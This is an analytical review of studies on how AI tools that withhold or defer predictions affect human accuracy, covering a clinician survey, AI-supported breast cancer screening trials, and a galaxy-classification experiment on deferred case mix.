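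The tool made 135 predictions, three for each patient. The researchers used the correct answers to choose 28 predictions to withhold, on which the tool's accuracy averaged 10%. Its accuracy averaged 91% on the other 107, which both groups saw. A real system could not choose so well, but this method let the researchers study how people respond to a withheld prediction without also testing how well a model can detect its own errors. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper about confidence scores in medical AI, cites evidence that models rarely abstain where it matters clinically.

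Jabbour and colleagues call the withholding "deferral", but it is abstention in the sense used here, because the clinician makes every decision anyway. To check that participants in the second group understood it, they asked them before they used the tool what it meant when the tool made no prediction. Two of the options were that the tool had classified the condition as absent and that it had classified it as present. The correct option was that the tool might have classified it either way, was giving no input, and left the clinician to make their own assessment.

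### What happened to accuracy and errors

The next table covers only the 28 predictions that the tool got mostly wrong, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |
| Diagnosis: missed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
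| Treatment: accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Treatment: unnecessary | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Treatment: missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

Missed diagnoses and treatments are shares of the patients who had the condition. False positives and unnecessary treatments are shares of those who didn't.

Seeing wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 10 percentage points for diagnosis and 12 for treatment, and neither drop is likely to be due to chance. Withholding those predictions brought diagnostic accuracy back to within a point of its original level. Treatment accuracy recovered by only five points, though the remaining seven-point gap could be due to chance.

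The abstract describes the other change as relative increases of 18% in missed diagnoses (from 39% to 46%) and 35% in missed treatments (from 31% to 42%), compared with no AI. Only the increase in missed treatments is statistically reliable. The abstract also gives slightly different accuracy figures (66%, 56% and 64%), but they follow the same pattern.

The figures for treatment are slightly inconsistent, since error rates of 41% and 42% would imply an accuracy of 58–59%, not 55%. This is probably because the researchers estimated each rate with a separate statistical model. The mismatch is a reason not to give much weight to differences of two or three points.

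The tool also helped clinicians when its predictions were right. On those 107 predictions, the group with withholding was 83% accurate for treatment and 86% for diagnosis, compared with 76% and 80% without AI. If the two sets of predictions are weighted by size, overall treatment accuracy was highest when the wrong predictions were withheld, at about 77%, compared with 75% when every prediction was shown and 73% without AI.

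The effect on the total number of missed treatments is less clear. The rate of missed treatments rose by 11 points on the 28 withheld predictions and fell by four, possibly by chance, on the other 107. The two changes would cancel out if the 107 included nearly three times as many cases that needed treatment as the 28.

### Equal accuracy with more missed treatments

Accuracy can recover while missed diagnoses increase because it counts every error equally. If a share *p* of patients have a condition, then

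change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × fall in false-positive rate − *p* × rise in false-negative rate

Compared with no AI, withholding a prediction lowered the false-positive rate for diagnosis by seven percentage points and raised the false-negative rate by seven. If half of the patients have the condition, accuracy stays the same.

In signal detection terms, the rates in the table correspond to a d′ for diagnosis of about 0.9 without AI, 0.3 with wrong predictions shown and 0.9 with them withheld. So when wrong predictions were withheld, clinicians could tell sick patients from healthy ones about as well as they could without AI, but they needed more evidence before making a diagnosis. For treatment, d′ fell from 0.7 without AI to 0.1 with wrong predictions shown, and recovered only to 0.4 with them withheld.

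*OmniMed-Jev* cites the study as evidence that deferral "does not remove error but relocates it". This is accurate for the diagnoses, where false negatives replaced false positives, but less so for the treatments. Clinicians gave about as many unnecessary treatments as they did without AI, so nothing offset the extra missed treatments.

Here is an invented example of ten patients, five of whom have pneumonia and need antibiotics:

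| Patient | Has pneumonia | Decision without AI | Decision with prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Treat | Treat |
| 2 | Yes | Treat | Treat |
| 3 | Yes | Treat | Don't treat (missed) |
| 4 | Yes | Treat | Don't treat (missed) |
| 5 | Yes | Don't treat (missed) | Don't treat (missed) |
| 6 | No | Treat (unnecessary) | Don't treat |
| 7 | No | Treat (unnecessary) | Don't treat |
| 8 | No | Don't treat | Don't treat |
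| 9 | No | Don't treat | Don't treat |
| 10 | No | Don't treat | Don't treat |

Both sets of decisions are right for seven patients out of ten, but the first misses one needed treatment and gives two unnecessary ones, while the second misses three needed treatments. If missing a needed treatment does five times as much harm as giving an unnecessary one, the first set does 7 units of harm (5 + 2) and the second does 15. A hospital that measured only accuracy would find 70% for both sets and conclude that withholding predictions had no effect.

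Something like this seems to have happened in a British breast screening trial, in which 50 readers examined mammograms from 180 patients with and without a computer tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool had no statistically significant effect on how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled for more tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the readers' reports on individual areas of the images. Readers were more likely to detect a cancerous area if the tool had marked it and less likely if it hadn't, and these opposite effects had largely cancelled out in the totals.

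### Silence as a negative finding

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Consistent with this, clinicians missed about as many treatments when the tool showed no prediction (42%) as when it wrongly predicted that a condition was absent (41%). Automation bias may also be especially strong in this situation. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, it is reportedly strongest when a machine's advice is that a case is normal.

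Other results fit less well with the idea that clinicians took a withheld prediction as a "no". If they had, they should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did without AI, but the rate barely changed. False-positive diagnoses did fall, though perhaps by chance. Clinicians also rated patients as slightly harder to assess when the tool withheld a prediction, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. They would presumably have found patients easier to assess if they thought the tool had ruled out a condition.

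The scores that remained visible may have influenced clinicians more than the missing one. The 28 withheld predictions concerned 23 patients, and clinicians could still see 41 other predictions about those patients. Jabbour and colleagues mention availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily, which would favour the conditions with visible scores. A clinician could also favour those conditions by reasoning that if the tool gives heart failure a score of 90, heart failure explains why the patient can't breathe properly, so there is less need to suspect pneumonia as well. This reasoning can fail because some patients have both.

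Researchers could test these explanations by studying patients whose visible scores are all low. A clinician who takes a withheld prediction as a "no" should still miss the withheld condition. One who is looking for whatever explains the breathing failure should become more likely to diagnose it, since the low scores make the alternatives seem less likely.

Clinicians may also have missed more treatments later in the survey because they were tired, since the patients without AI always came first. But missed treatments didn't increase when the tool's predictions were right, and those predictions came equally late. The tool's help could have masked some tiredness there, though.

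Earlier research on mammograms gives some support to the idea that people take the absence of a mark as a negative finding. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers mammograms from 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, with the output of a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool. The tool had failed to mark the right area in 20 of those 30. The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. Another 19 readers did significantly better on the same images without the tool, and the gap was widest for the cancers that the tool had missed. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

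Readers of those mammograms also had a better reason to be reassured, because the tool had checked the whole image and the absence of a mark was some evidence against cancer. A withheld prediction provides no such evidence, at least according to the instructions from Jabbour and colleagues.

People make similar inferences outside medicine. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that warnings on some fake news headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers apparently assumed that a headline with no warning had passed a check. A clinician who sees scores for two conditions out of three might likewise assume that the tool would have flagged the third if it were a concern, even after correctly answering a question about what a missing score means.

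### Experience and training

Clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before seemed to cope better with withheld predictions. Compared with no AI, withholding predictions raised their rate of missed treatments by two percentage points, against 13 points for clinicians who had never used such a tool. Their treatment accuracy also recovered fully, while clinicians new to these tools regained only three of the 12 points they had lost when shown wrong predictions.

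This could be because people learn from experience what it means when a tool withholds a prediction, but the evidence is weak. Only 78 participants had used such a tool, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for statistical significance because the study was too small to compare subgroups. The difference is also much smaller for missed diagnoses, which rose by five points among clinicians who had used such a tool and eight among the others.

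Experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male, and either could account for the difference. They were also more likely to be physicians, but that probably doesn't explain it, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners. These two groups differed more when they were shown wrong predictions, which lowered treatment accuracy by 10 points among physicians and 18 among the others.

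Jabbour and colleagues think that formal training might reduce missed treatments by teaching clinicians to keep considering a condition when the tool gives no prediction. That seems worth trying, since participants had only brief instructions and one comprehension question. But *OmniMed-Jev* cites a study in which biased or overconfident AI output lowered clinicians' accuracy even after AI literacy training. That study was about bad advice rather than missing advice, so it doesn't rule out the kind of training Jabbour and colleagues propose.

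The participants also worked through written cases in a survey that took about 20 minutes. In a hospital, a clinician who leaves out a treatment can usually order more tests and see whether the patient gets worse, so some of the omissions might be temporary. But a busy clinician has less time to consider a condition that the tool doesn't mention.

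## Breast-cancer scans referred to radiologists

The evidence on breast screening comes from everyday clinical work, unlike Jabbour and colleagues' survey. Two studies in Germany and Sweden, covering more than half a million women, found that screening with AI detected more cancers while about as many women were called back for further tests. But radiologists still read every scan in both studies, so the results only partly show what would happen if an AI cleared the easy scans by itself.

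### How screening works

In the German programme, women aged 50 to 69 have two X-rays of each breast. Two radiologists then read the scan independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 42 were recalled and about 6 were found to have breast cancer.

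A radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, and many screening programmes are short of radiologists. When two radiologists read each scan, the second reading doubles the work but finds few extra cancers. A meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* put the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. An AI that could reliably identify normal scans would save radiologists a lot of time.

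### Decision referral on past scans

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a form of deferral called decision referral. The AI gives each scan a score from 0 to 1. It classifies the scan as normal if the score is below a lower cut-off and as suspicious if the score is above an upper one. It refers scans that score in between to a radiologist, without showing its own assessment. The camera-trap system deferred pictures using the same kind of interval.

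The table shows how this worked on past scans from two German screening sites that were not involved in developing the AI. "Cancers detected" is a percentage of the cancers that double reading found, so a pair of radiologists would score 100% by definition.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared | Scans the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
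| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, set to clear more scans | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, set to detect more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall but more accurate on the scans where it was confident, so dividing the scans between them worked better than using either alone. In a group of 10,000 women with 60 detectable cancers among them, dividing the scans at the main setting would find one or two more cancers than a single radiologist would, with about 100 fewer false alarms.

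Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a form of learning to defer, in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It learns from past cases when to rely on the AI's score and when to rely on the clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a paper on staging liver disease, cites CoDoC as a way to combine the strengths of radiologists and AI. The paper's own decision model reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

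Both decision referral and CoDoC relied on readings that clinicians had made before any deferral. The radiologists in Leibig and colleagues' data had read the full mix of scans without AI. The simulation assumed that they would make the same decisions if they received only the uncertain scans, and that they would accept the AI's answer on all the others.

Leibig and colleagues argue that if radiologists corrected some of the AI's mistakes, the results could only improve on the simulation. But radiologists could also overrule correct answers, as people often did in the face-matching experiments. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and say that the algorithm could not be held directly accountable for it, but a screening programme would still miss the cancers that radiologists wrongly ruled out.

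The recorded data could also understate the benefits. They included only cancers that double reading had found, so a cancer that the AI detected but both radiologists missed would not have counted as a correct detection. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the study and employed several of the researchers, including Leibig.

New scans may also differ from old ones. Researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, then ran it on 9,266 new cases without affecting patients' care. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the new cases differed enough to require recalibrating the AI's threshold.

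### Two studies in working clinics

The German study, PRAIM, evaluated Vara's system at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI tagged scans as "normal" in the radiologist's list when it had high confidence that they were clear. When it rated a scan as highly suspicious, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then judged the scan to be normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this the "safety net".

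Of the scans that at least one radiologist read with the AI, the AI tagged 59% as "normal" and rated 1.5% suspicious enough to trigger the alert. It gave no opinion on the other 39%. The AI abstained on these scans rather than deferring them, since radiologists also decided the scans tagged "normal".

The Swedish trial, MASAI, used an AI called Transpara to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read scans scored below 10, and two read those scored 10. The control group had the usual two readings without AI.

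Radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them. The researchers told them to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the score was an obvious false alarm. The AI scored nearly every scan, but a radiologist always made the final decision.

### Detection and recall

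| | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 260,739 | 201,079 | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% | 30.5% | 25.5% |

Cancer detection was 18% higher with AI in PRAIM (95% confidence interval 6% to 31%) and 29% higher in MASAI (9% to 51%). The differences in recall could be due to chance in both studies. In MASAI, using AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. PRAIM kept double reading, so AI did not reduce the number of readings there.

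MASAI's comparison is easier to trust than PRAIM's because software assigned the women to groups at random after their X-rays. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI, and some chose after seeing whether the scan was tagged "normal". These radiologists read the tagged scans in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for examining suspicious scans.

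The PRAIM figures in the table are therefore adjusted for which radiologists read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recall was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After adjustment, recall was slightly lower with AI. The AI group had more "normal" scans, which should have lowered its recall rate, so the higher raw rate probably reflects which radiologists used the AI most. The evidence that AI raised detection is fairly solid, since detection was also higher with AI in the raw figures and in MASAI, but the lower recall rate in PRAIM depends on the adjustment.

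PRAIM has the advantage of being more varied than MASAI. It included 119 radiologists and five makes of X-ray equipment, whereas MASAI had 16 radiologists at one reading centre and one make of equipment. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* also notes that MASAI's radiologists had moderate to high experience, so less experienced readers might get different results.

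*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports interval cancers from MASAI's longer follow-up. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round. The AI group had 82 and the control group had 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the confidence interval ruled out an increase above 18%.

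Sensitivity, in the medical sense, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer cancers appearing afterwards. The next screening round might have found many of the extra cancers, in which case women gain from earlier treatment, but others might never have caused harm.

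That concern is greater for PRAIM, where most of the additional cancers were still confined to the milk ducts, than for MASAI, where most were invasive. In PRAIM, detection of cancers confined to the ducts rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but that increase could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues planned two to three years of follow-up to see whether the extra detections prevent later cancers.

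Neither study can show which part of its system made the difference. MASAI at the same time changed the number of readers, showed them scores and marks, and gave them an instruction about recalls. A third group with single reading and no AI would have helped separate these effects, but it would probably have been hard to justify to the women in it.

### How radiologists responded to the AI

In their earlier simulation, Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every alert about a suspicious scan. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts after judging a scan normal and changed their minds on 1,077 of them (48%). These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

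The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000, so the alert may account for most of the gain. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some of them. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every "normal" answer, but in PRAIM they sent 5% of the scans tagged "normal" to a consensus conference. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls.

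The tag may also have led radiologists to overlook some cancers. The AI also assessed the control group's scans, but the radiologists reading them did not see its results. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the AI classified as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. Radiologists using the AI found 20 among 154,891 such scans, or 0.13 per 1,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

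This resembles the missed diagnoses that followed withheld predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, though here the AI tagged the scan as normal. The evidence is weak because the numbers are small and radiologists varied in how much they used the AI. The AI group's recall rate on these scans was slightly higher than the control group's, which doesn't suggest that the tag made radiologists less cautious. Even if the effect is real, the loss of about 16 cancer diagnoses is much smaller than the 204 diagnoses that followed alerts.

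Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared all the "normal" scans without a radiologist, which would be true deferral. Detection would still have been 17% higher than in the control group, and recall would have been 15% lower. But they used readings from radiologists who also saw the normal scans, so the calculation has the same weakness as the earlier simulation.

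If the scans tagged "normal" were removed, radiologists would come across cancer about two and a half times as often. In the AI group, they found about 6 cancers per 1,000 scans overall, but about 16 per 1,000 among scans without that tag. Seeing cancer more often might make them more alert to it or more inclined to recall healthy women, and the recorded readings can't show which.

MASAI's researchers wanted radiologists to respond to this kind of information. They expected that a reader who knew a scan had a low score would raise fewer false alarms, and that one who knew it had a high score would miss fewer cancers. Lång and colleagues report how much the groups differed, from an early analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group:

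| AI score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers detected | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Lång and colleagues conclude that seeing the scores didn't seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the overall rate of false positives was unchanged. That is reassuring about false positives, but readers could also have relied on low scores and missed cancers. The overall rate could also have stayed the same because false positives fell on low-scoring scans and rose on high-scoring ones, much as opposite effects cancelled out in the British trial of computer-aided detection. The later finding that interval cancers did not increase makes serious harm less likely, but it doesn't show how readers behaved at each score.

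The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with the highest scores, despite the instruction to recall them unless the scan was an obvious false alarm. This shows that they didn't follow the AI blindly.

A better test is under way. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team is running the same AI on the control group's scans. The researchers can then compare how radiologists read scans with similar scores with and without seeing those scores.

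### Reading time, accuracy and trust

PRAIM measured how long radiologists spent on each scan, but only when they used the AI. The median was 16 seconds for scans tagged "normal", 30 seconds for scans with no label and 99 seconds for scans with an alert. These times don't show whether the tag made reading faster, because normal scans may be quicker to read anyway and there are no times for similar scans read without AI.

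As with the camera-trap pictures, counting scans exaggerates the work that deferral would save. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on "normal" scans and 67 seconds on the others. Removing the normal ones would eliminate 59% of the AI group's scans but only about 46% of the reading time:

(0.594 × 39) / (0.594 × 39 + 0.406 × 67) ≈ 0.46

Lång and colleagues counted readings in the MASAI trial but did not time them. They estimate that the AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work over the first 80,000 women, assuming 50 scans an hour. This estimate could be too high, because the AI removed second readings only from scans with lower scores, which are probably quicker to read. Radiologists might also take longer over a scan when they know that nobody else will check it.

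Neither study isolates the effect of deferral on accuracy. In PRAIM, the natural comparison would be between unlabelled scans read with the AI and similar scans read without it, but some radiologists in the second group would have known that the AI had not tagged their scans as normal. These radiologists had read the "normal" scans first and then switched software to read the rest. The remaining scans counted as controls if the other radiologist didn't use the AI either.

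Neither study measured trust. PRAIM radiologists' choice of whether to use the AI is a poor measure of it, because that choice depended partly on things like whether the software let them zoom in on all four images at once. The 48% acceptance rate for alerts measures reliance rather than trust.

In MASAI, the AI group's cancer detection rate was 20% higher than the control group's in the early analysis and 29% higher by the end. Hernström and colleagues speculate that radiologists came to trust the AI more as they got used to it and saw cancers confirmed in scans it had flagged. Subtracting the early counts from the final ones gives about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 4.6 without among the last 26,000 or so women, compared with 6.1 and 5.1 in the early analysis. The gap therefore widened partly because detection fell in the control group, which growing trust in the AI would not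 explain, and the whole change is small enough to be due to chance.

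## Galaxy images when most deferred cases are of one kind

If an AI cleared normal mammograms by itself, a larger share of the scans radiologists read would show cancer, and past readings can't show how radiologists would respond to that change. Pesenti and colleagues tested the effect of the mix of cases directly. They found that under common deferral rules, the mix sent to people differs from the original mix, and that people then make more mistakes on whichever kind of case is most common among those deferred.

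### Why deferral changes the mix

Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral rules on chest X-rays, galaxy images, text that might be hate speech and everyday photographs. The rules were selective prediction, a comparison of the model's confidence with the person's, and the loss function that Mozannar and colleagues designed for larger datasets. One class of chest X-ray made up 3.21% of the training data. When the rules deferred 10% of all X-rays (90% coverage), they deferred 38–48% of that class.

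Even a well-calibrated model tends to be unsure about rare cases. Suppose the common class is about 30 times as frequent as the rare one, and an X-ray shows signs that are 30 times as likely in the rare class. These ratios cancel out, so the model gives the rare class a score of about 50%. If the signs pointed just as strongly to the common class, the model would give that class a score of 99.9%. A confidence threshold would therefore defer the first X-ray and keep the second. The model also has few rare examples to learn from, which further lowers its confidence on them. When Pesenti and colleagues varied the imbalance in the training data, the make-up of the deferred set changed under all three rules.

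A rare class can be heavily over-represented in the deferred set and still be a minority there. Its share of the set is

(its share of all cases × the fraction of it that the rule defers) / deferral rate

If new X-rays have the same mix as the training data, the rare class would make up 12–15% of the deferred X-rays, or four to five times its normal share. The other 85–88% would still be of the common class. But if the rare class made up 20% of all cases and the rule deferred 40% of it, it would make up 80% of the deferred cases.

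The result can also be a nearly even mix. Most camera-trap pictures are empty, but the ones that Bondi and colleagues' system deferred were a nearly even mix. In large hospitals, the mix may change more than once. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, write that an automated analyser often screens images of blood first. A technologist then sees a set with a higher proportion of diseased samples, and a pathologist sees a set with a higher proportion still, though both may know that disease is rarer among patients as a whole.

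### The galaxy experiment

In the second half of their study, Pesenti and colleagues took galaxy images that one of the rules had deferred and asked people to sort them into smooth and non-smooth. A smooth galaxy fades gradually in all directions from its centre, while a non-smooth one has visible structure, such as spiral arms or a bar.

The 226 participants each classified 150 images, shown in random order. Smooth galaxies made up 50% of the images for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. All three groups saw images from the same two pools of 135 images each, so differences in accuracy should come from the mix rather than from harder images. Everyone read that an AI had deferred these images because involving a person was safer or better. Nobody saw the AI's predictions, learned the mix or found out whether their answers were right.

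| Accuracy on | When 90% of images were of this kind | When 50% were | When 10% were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth galaxies | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Non-smooth galaxies | about 65% | about 78% | 86% |

The two approximate figures were calculated from each group's overall accuracy. People did worst on each kind of galaxy when that kind was in the majority. Of the differences between neighbouring columns, only the one between 72% and 79% could easily be due to chance.

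This contradicts the standard deferral rules' assumption that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases they see. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 17 percentage points lower when they were common than when they were rare. In the earlier three-band example, a drop of only five points was enough to make deferring band B pointless.

Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix, 65% with mostly smooth galaxies and 66% with mostly non-smooth ones. But the mix had no significant overall effect in the main statistical test (p = 0.74), probably because the test gives equal weight to the two kinds of galaxy, however many of each a person saw. Weighted that way, the three groups averaged about 75%, 74% and 72%. An organisation that defers mostly smooth galaxies would still see the full ten-point drop in accuracy, because most of the answers it gets would be about smooth galaxies.

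Converting these averages to d′ gives about 1.4 for the even mix, 1.4 for the mostly smooth one and 1.2 for the mostly non-smooth one. People could tell the galaxies apart about as well in all three groups, but with an uneven mix they leaned towards the answer that was rarely right. The group with 90% smooth galaxies answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time, although giving that answer for every image would have scored 90%.

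### Missing rare cases or doubting long runs

The best-known effect of a lopsided mix is the opposite: under the prevalence effect, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

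Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The galaxy participants who saw mostly smooth galaxies were right on 86% of the non-smooth ones, the highest figure in the table. If they had behaved like the people in the visual search studies, they would have called too many galaxies smooth and missed the non-smooth ones.

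Pesenti and colleagues think the test-taker's effect is a better explanation. A student who has answered "C" to four exam questions in a row may doubt the fifth "C" and choose something else, because she expects the answers to be spread more evenly. Similarly, a participant who has just called eight galaxies smooth might doubt that the ninth is smooth too. In a set that is 90% smooth, any eight consecutive images have a 43% chance of all being smooth, compared with 0.4% in an even set. Doubting such runs would lower accuracy on the common kind and raise it on the rare kind, which matches the table.

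The participants also had some reason to expect an even split, since the instructions had shown them six examples of each kind. And if an AI can't decide between two answers, it is natural to guess that each is right about half the time.

### The evidence from runs of answers

To look for the test-taker's effect more directly, Pesenti and colleagues examined the trials on which participants switched from their previous answer. In both lopsided groups, a switch was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers. The odds of a correct switch fell with each extra answer in the run, by about 8% when most galaxies were smooth and by about 5% when most were non-smooth. The group with the even mix showed no such decline.

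However, this pattern could appear even if runs had no influence on people. When most galaxies are smooth, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers and ends with a switch to "non-smooth". That answer is wrong about 80% of the time in this group because so few of the galaxies are non-smooth. Short runs more often end with a switch to "smooth", which is nearly always right.

By a rough calculation, a participant who judged every image separately, with the accuracies in the table, would be right in about 64% of switches after a single answer, 43% after a run of five and 27% after a run of ten. A better test would take only the smooth galaxies and compare how often people misjudged them after long and short runs of "smooth" answers. Someone with the test-taker's effect would misjudge them more often after long runs, while a participant who judged every image separately would do equally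 well after both.

Pesenti and colleagues call their analysis of runs exploratory and inconclusive. They chose the number of participants to detect an effect of the mix, and did not control the length of the runs, which depended on chance and people's own answers. The lower accuracy on the common kind of galaxy doesn't depend on this analysis, and it is much stronger evidence against the prevalence effect than the runs are for the test-taker's effect.

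A third possibility is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rare. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots were blue. When blue dots became scarce, people who got no feedback started to call more of the ambiguous, purplish dots blue. Someone who rarely sees a non-smooth galaxy might likewise start to count a faint smudge as structure.

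This would produce the same table as the test-taker's effect, but the extra mistakes would fall mainly on ambiguous galaxies, whatever the person had answered just before. One might also expect concept change to build up as people see more images. Accuracy in the galaxy study stayed about the same across three blocks of 50 images, which is weak evidence against a gradual change, though people could have adjusted within the first few dozen images.

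### Feedback and knowledge of the mix

Feedback may explain why the galaxy results differ from much of the earlier work. Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. They also describe a face-matching study by Papesh and colleagues that found the effect only with feedback.

In their own experiments, Lyu and colleagues asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out blast cells, which are abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell, though the change was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, neither group reliably changed how readily it reported them. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions,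 found a similar pattern.

People learn from feedback that the target is rare. Without it, someone who keeps answering "no" can't tell whether there is little to find or whether they are missing things. But people can also learn the mix in other ways. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people showed the prevalence effect without feedback when they were told how common the blast cells were. The galaxy participants had neither feedback nor information about the mix, and under those conditions the prevalence effect tends to be weak or absent.

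The choice of images also limits how far the study's result generalizes. The researchers hand-picked them, leaving out poor-quality images, unusual viewing angles and galaxies on which fewer than 60% of the original volunteers had agreed. A real deferred set would contain more of these difficult images. People's expectations might influence their answers even more on such images, which give them less to go on, but this is a guess.

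Participants also didn't see the AI's answer. If a system deferred a case but still displayed its best guess, a series of "smooth" predictions could reassure people that a long run of smooth galaxies was real. Because every participant was told the same thing about the AI, the study can't show whether the deferral itself mattered. People might respond the same way to a lopsided mix if a colleague had chosen the images.

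### An officer who sees mostly genuine travellers

Impostors are rare, so the large majority of pairs that a border gate defers are probably genuine matches. Nearly all of them may be, even if the gate defers a large share of impostors. None of these experiments gave border officers deferred pairs, so applying the results to them is an inference, and the two effects predict opposite mistakes.

Suppose the gate defers 90 genuine pairs and 10 impostor pairs. If the officer responded to this mix as the galaxy participants did to mostly smooth images, the officer's accuracy would be ten percentage points lower on genuine travellers and eight points higher on impostors than with an even mix. The officer would wrongly stop nine more genuine travellers and catch about one more impostor.

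If the prevalence effect dominated instead, the officer would let more impostors through. Mueller cites an unaided face-matching experiment in which people missed nearly 50% of mismatches when a tenth of the pairs were mismatched, compared with 25% when half were. At those rates, the officer would miss about five of the ten impostors instead of two or three. The evidence is mixed, though, as Kokje and colleagues cite two other studies that found no significant difference.

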